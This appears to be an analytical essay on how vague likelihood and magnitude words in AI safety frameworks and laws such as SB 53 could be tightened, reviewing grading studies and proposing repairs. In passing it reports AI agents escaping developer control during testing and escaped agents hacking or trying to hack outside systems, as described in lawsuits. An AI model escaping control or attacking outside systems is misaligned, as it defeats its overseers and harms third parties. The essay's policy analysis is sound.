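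Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that legislators should usually write a rule, with the details worked out in advance, when people will have to apply a law often, because otherwise each of them has to work out the details separately. A standard makes more sense for rare and varied situations. AI catastrophes are rare and varied, which favours a standard, but risk assessments are frequent, which favours a rule. The frequency of assessments seems to matter more here, because the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly concern assessment and reporting.

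Courts won't see most of those assessments. California exempts the summaries from its public records law, and only the Attorney General can bring a case for penalties under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable to the law and describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check them. But it also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

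Defenders of standards can reply that courts can interpret the words without waiting for a catastrophe, in cases about near misses, misleading statements and late reports. There may be many such cases. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If even a few such incidents led to judgments, developers would learn a lot about which escapes count as foreseeable.

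So far, the lawsuits rely on other laws. California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued five AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, under the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes escaped agents that hacked or tried to hack outside systems. These cases could produce useful decisions about what a careful developer should have foreseen, but the judges may never need to decide what "material" means in SB 53. The companies could also settle, which would leave no interpretation to follow.

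Cases that begin after an accident have another weakness, because people find events more foreseeable once they have happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some participants whether a city should take precautions against a flood, and asked others, who were told a flood had occurred, whether the city had been negligent not to take them. About three-quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions, but most of the second group considered the city negligent. If judges react the same way, they may apply a stricter standard of foreseeability than a careful safety committee would have thought reasonable beforehand. That could encourage caution, but it wouldn't help two committees agree on whether harm is foreseeable from a model that hasn't harmed anyone yet.

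Courts are therefore most likely to clarify these words for cyberattacks and escaped agents, which are already happening and leave plenty of evidence. They will probably do much less to clarify them for biological weapons, where developers hope never to see a case. New York's new office could act sooner by writing rules, and the European Commission can question a developer's reasoning without waiting for harm.

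Even then, the law may move too slowly. *Basic v. Levinson* came 54 years after Congress passed the securities law that the shareholders relied on. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out critical capabilities in the model.

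## Outside assessments of the wording and proposals to make it tighter

Researchers outside the companies can judge the wording of a safety framework as soon as it is published, without waiting for a court case. Several groups have tried to grade these frameworks.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria, including credibility, robustness and transparency. Clarity is one of the 21 indicators under these criteria. Alaga and colleagues worry that readers could disagree about what a company has promised if its commitment is imprecise. They didn't grade any real frameworks, and they admitted that graders might score inconsistently.

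### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the risk management organisation SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion had a checklist and seven possible marks, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" earned a lower mark than "we will". They weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

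Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure published documents, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly. A company also gains points for having a threshold, even if the threshold is much too high. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

The results on likelihood were especially poor:

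- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none stated what probability of severe harm it would accept.
- Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities, often because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful.
- None scored above 10% on measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed.

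Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment on every criterion. They got 51% overall but only 28% for risk analysis, the area that includes thresholds, and suggested that good methods for this area may not exist yet. The 28% looks too low, because OpenAI alone scored 28% in this area despite getting only 10% for its description of security thresholds. The Emirati company G42 got 90% for its description, so combining the best marks should give a higher total. Companies could therefore probably improve their thresholds more by copying each other than the study implies.

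The main complaint is that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". Even if readers agreed on what "material" means, they still wouldn't know what xAI would do, because "may" leaves the company free to do nothing. More precise likelihood words won't help much if the company doesn't commit to acting.

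The study didn't measure how well its scorers agreed. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks, and the team revised them until "disagreements were minimal". The paper gives two governance scores for some companies, such as 38% and 42% for G42, perhaps because one set comes from an earlier round. It also discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

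The team published its quotes and reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can check the marks. But a study that criticises vague wording should ideally have had two people score each framework separately and reported how often they agreed.

### Who should decide what is acceptable

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The MPs want the government, accountable to Parliament, to have the final say on which risks society should accept. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it isn't a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

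Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk limits, since weighing possible deaths against benefits and the cost of safeguards is a political choice more than a technical one. But giving regulators the decision wouldn't make "acceptable" any more precise. If they left the word undefined, they would have the same freedom that companies have now.

### The confidence behind vague wording

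Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that vague wording about risks companies can't measure is overconfident, though companies may see it as modest. They wrote the essay for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which publishes such pieces as personal views. They reviewed five frameworks published by early 2025 and found no probabilities in any of them and no process for producing well-calibrated ones.

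They argue that each framework works only if the company has thought of every important danger, its tests catch those dangers, and its safeguards hold. A company that doesn't estimate the chance of failure at each stage is in effect treating it as negligible. They show this by adding missing words to the companies' sentences. Google DeepMind wrote that it would apply certain safeguards to "models reaching" a critical level, and they insert "assessed as" before "reaching", because a model could reach the level unnoticed and not get the safeguards.

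Small doubts at each stage of risk management add up. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that it has overlooked an important danger, a 10% chance that its tests missed one, and a 10% chance that its safeguards will fail. If the three are independent, the chance that everything works is 0.9³, or about 73%. The other 27% is the chance of at least one gap in the company's risk management, not the chance of a catastrophe.

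Collman and colleagues want companies to publish the total risk they expect to create, the risk they are willing to accept, how reliable their safeguards are, and how often their tests miss real dangers or raise false alarms. They also ask what level of confidence Google DeepMind means by "cannot rule out", which the company could easily clarify.

The essay seems right that a company can't avoid making an estimate. By releasing a model, the company acts as though the remaining risk is small enough, whether or not anyone has written a number down. But this doesn't prove that the unstated estimate is too low. That depends on how dangerous the models are, and the essay is no more exact about this than the frameworks, since it concludes that the likelihood of an extinction-level disaster is "very high". Some of its examples are also out of date. For instance, it criticises Anthropic for leaving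 highly persuasive models out of its commitments, and Google DeepMind has since added a threshold for manipulation.

### Five repairs

AI developers could all adopt one fixed scale of likelihood words. The UN climate panel's scale would suit rules about releasing models better than the American intelligence scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Taken literally, a rule that allowed release when a disaster was "very unlikely" on the American scale would forbid it when the chance was 1%. The climate panel's "very unlikely" has no lower limit, so it avoids this problem. But the panel's lowest term covers everything below 1%, which is far too coarse for catastrophes, and readers hardly use a scale printed on a separate page.

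The evidence for bracketed numbers is better, since printing the range in the sentence raised readers' agreement with the American scale from 32% to 66%. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) goes further and recommends replacing verbal phrases with precise numbers, so that people in organisations respond to how likely something is rather than to how someone framed it.

A company that won't publish numerical probabilities could at least rank its likelihood words, as accounting rules do with "probable", "reasonably possible" and "remote". Petridis and colleagues found that people and language models rank probability words in much the same way, even when they attach different numbers to them. Stelling and colleagues gave higher marks to thresholds with several levels than to those with one, though this shows only what the graders preferred.

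A company can replace an adverb with a description of what a model has to do. OpenAI did this when it set its threshold for AI self-improvement at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time. Nobody has run an experiment comparing such descriptions with adverbs, so the best evidence comes from actual decisions, such as OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached Critical. In that case, outsiders could compare the attacks with the definition.

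Outside reviewers could write down what they take a word to mean before they give a verdict. Alaga and colleagues suggest surveying more than 20 experts, if a company can find that many, and reporting how much their grades vary and why. They also suggest a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them and can then change their answers. The first answers should be kept, because people may later move towards the view of the most prominent expert instead of the best argument. Companies would also have to let reviewers publish. All 12 companies in the SaferAI study scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside findings.

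### One criterion rewritten five ways

Anthropic's 2025 standard for its ASL-3 safeguards contained several terms that these proposals could tighten. It required that attackers with realistic access and resources be "highly unlikely" to be able to "consistently elicit" from a model information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools.

Before adding a number, Anthropic would have to decide what it measured. "Highly unlikely" could refer to each attacker's chance of success or to the chance that anyone succeeds. If each of 50 attackers independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The versions below that need a probability therefore use the chance that at least one attacker succeeds within a year of release. All the numbers are illustrative.

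| Repair | New wording | What it forbids that the original doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scale | "Highly unlikely" means below 10%, as on NATO's scale | Release when staff put the chance at 15% |
| Bracketed number | "Highly unlikely [below 2%]" | Release when staff put the chance at 5% |
| Ranked words | "Highly unlikely" is below "unlikely", and staff must rank this risk against the others in the same report | Calling this risk "highly unlikely" when staff think it at least as probable as one they call "unlikely" |
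| Described test | 50 teams of biology graduates each spend 40 hours trying to get past the safeguards, and at most one team gets full answers to half the questions | Release after two teams succeed, however small staff think the risk is |
| Recorded readings | Five outside reviewers separately record the range they give "highly unlikely" and whether the safeguards meet it, and Anthropic publishes all five answers | Announcing that the safeguards are good enough without disclosing that three reviewers disagreed |

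The choice of scale can change whether a case passes. On the British scale, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%, so the 15% case in the first row would pass. A number in brackets avoids this problem and lets the company set a stricter limit for a worse harm.

The ranked version is the weakest because if staff raised all their estimates tenfold, the order and every verdict would stay the same. It would still catch a company that gave a risk a milder label just before a release.

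The described test is the only version that can block a release against the staff's own judgment, but it can miss weaknesses in the safeguards. Safeguards that let 10% of such teams through would pass only about 3% of the time, but those that let 5% through would pass about 28% of the time. Real attackers might also be more skilled or patient than the volunteers.

None of the first four versions defines "greatly increases". Anthropic could define it by running an uplift trial with a fixed baseline. The company might require that people with the leaked answers complete at most 1.5 times as many steps of a harmless substitute task as people using 2023 tools. The original wording allows the company to count a rival's latest model among the "other available tools", and a fixed baseline would prevent this.

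### Matching the repair to the word

Bracketed numbers suit probability words best, because these words already refer to a range and the numbers only have to mark where that range ends. Ranking is a fallback for companies that refuse to publish numbers.

Attaching a number to a possibility word turns it into a probability word, but describing a test can keep the criterion cautious and make it possible to satisfy. For example, a company could treat a model as dangerous because the company "cannot rule out" an ability, and state in advance which test results would rule it out. OpenAI's indicative thresholds in biology work roughly like this.

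Magnitude words need a baseline and a described test. A bracket such as "significantly [at least threefold]" would settle arguments about the ratio but not about how much risk the increase adds. Recording how people interpret a word helps with any kind of word, and it may be the only one of these fixes that helps much with "acceptable", because disagreements about that word come from disagreements about values.

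### Objections to numbers

The main objection to using numbers is that nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Experts' guesses could differ by a factor of 100, so a company could defend almost any decision.

Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering requires a number even when it is a guess, because people can then criticise and improve it. Inviting that criticism is partly the purpose of publishing the number. This is a good answer for public debate, but it doesn't settle what a committee should do when its estimate runs from 0.01% to 5% and the limit is 1%. The company could decide in advance to compare the top of the range with the limit, so that greater uncertainty leads to more caution.

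Koessler and colleagues more practically suggest using the numbers mainly to set capability thresholds. For example, a company might decide that its model may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, and expect ten groups to attempt one. The model can then add about 0.1 points to each group's chance. Staff work out which ability would add that much, perhaps breaking into a typical company's network without human help, and make it the threshold. The committee then tests for that ability and doesn't have to estimate the risk again for every model. The arithmetic could still be badly wrong, but outsiders could see which assumption to dispute.

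Teams can also game numerical limits. If the limit is 1%, a team that wants to release its model has a reason to produce an estimate of 0.9%. This is a serious problem, but verbal limits create the same incentive. A team can change "unlikely" to "very unlikely" with even less effort, and nobody can show that its estimate has shifted. Having outsiders make the estimate, or at least publish their own beside the company's, would help more than returning to verbal limits.

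False comfort is harder to deal with, because a figure such as 0.3% looks like a measurement and readers may forget that it covers only the dangers the company thought of. Eight of the 12 companies scored 0% for committing to look for unknown risks, and the rest scored 10%. Companies could publish an estimate for unlisted dangers beside the others, but it would be the least reliable of them. They could also publish forecasts that can be checked within months, such as the chance that someone will find a serious jailbreak within 30 days of release. A good record on those forecasts would be some evidence of sound judgment, but only weak evidence about catastrophes.

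Exact thresholds can also go out of date within months as models improve, though this is a stronger objection to tests than to limits on risk. A rule that no model may add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic each year would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's, but next year's models might pass or fail every question in a fixed test. Koessler and colleagues count it as an advantage that risk limits stay relevant, because such limits don't lock a company into safeguards that turn out to be premature.

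Companies will therefore have to replace their tests, and outsiders need a way to tell whether a change updates a test or weakens it. In 2025, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from its threshold for faster AI research, leaving only "substantially accelerating". xAI's February 2025 draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes and the reason for each, and credit Anthropic with explaining its 2026 rewrite at length. A company could also apply both the old and new wording to any model it has already tested. If xAI had done that with Grok 4, readers would have learned from the company that the model exceeded the draft's cyberattack thresholds.
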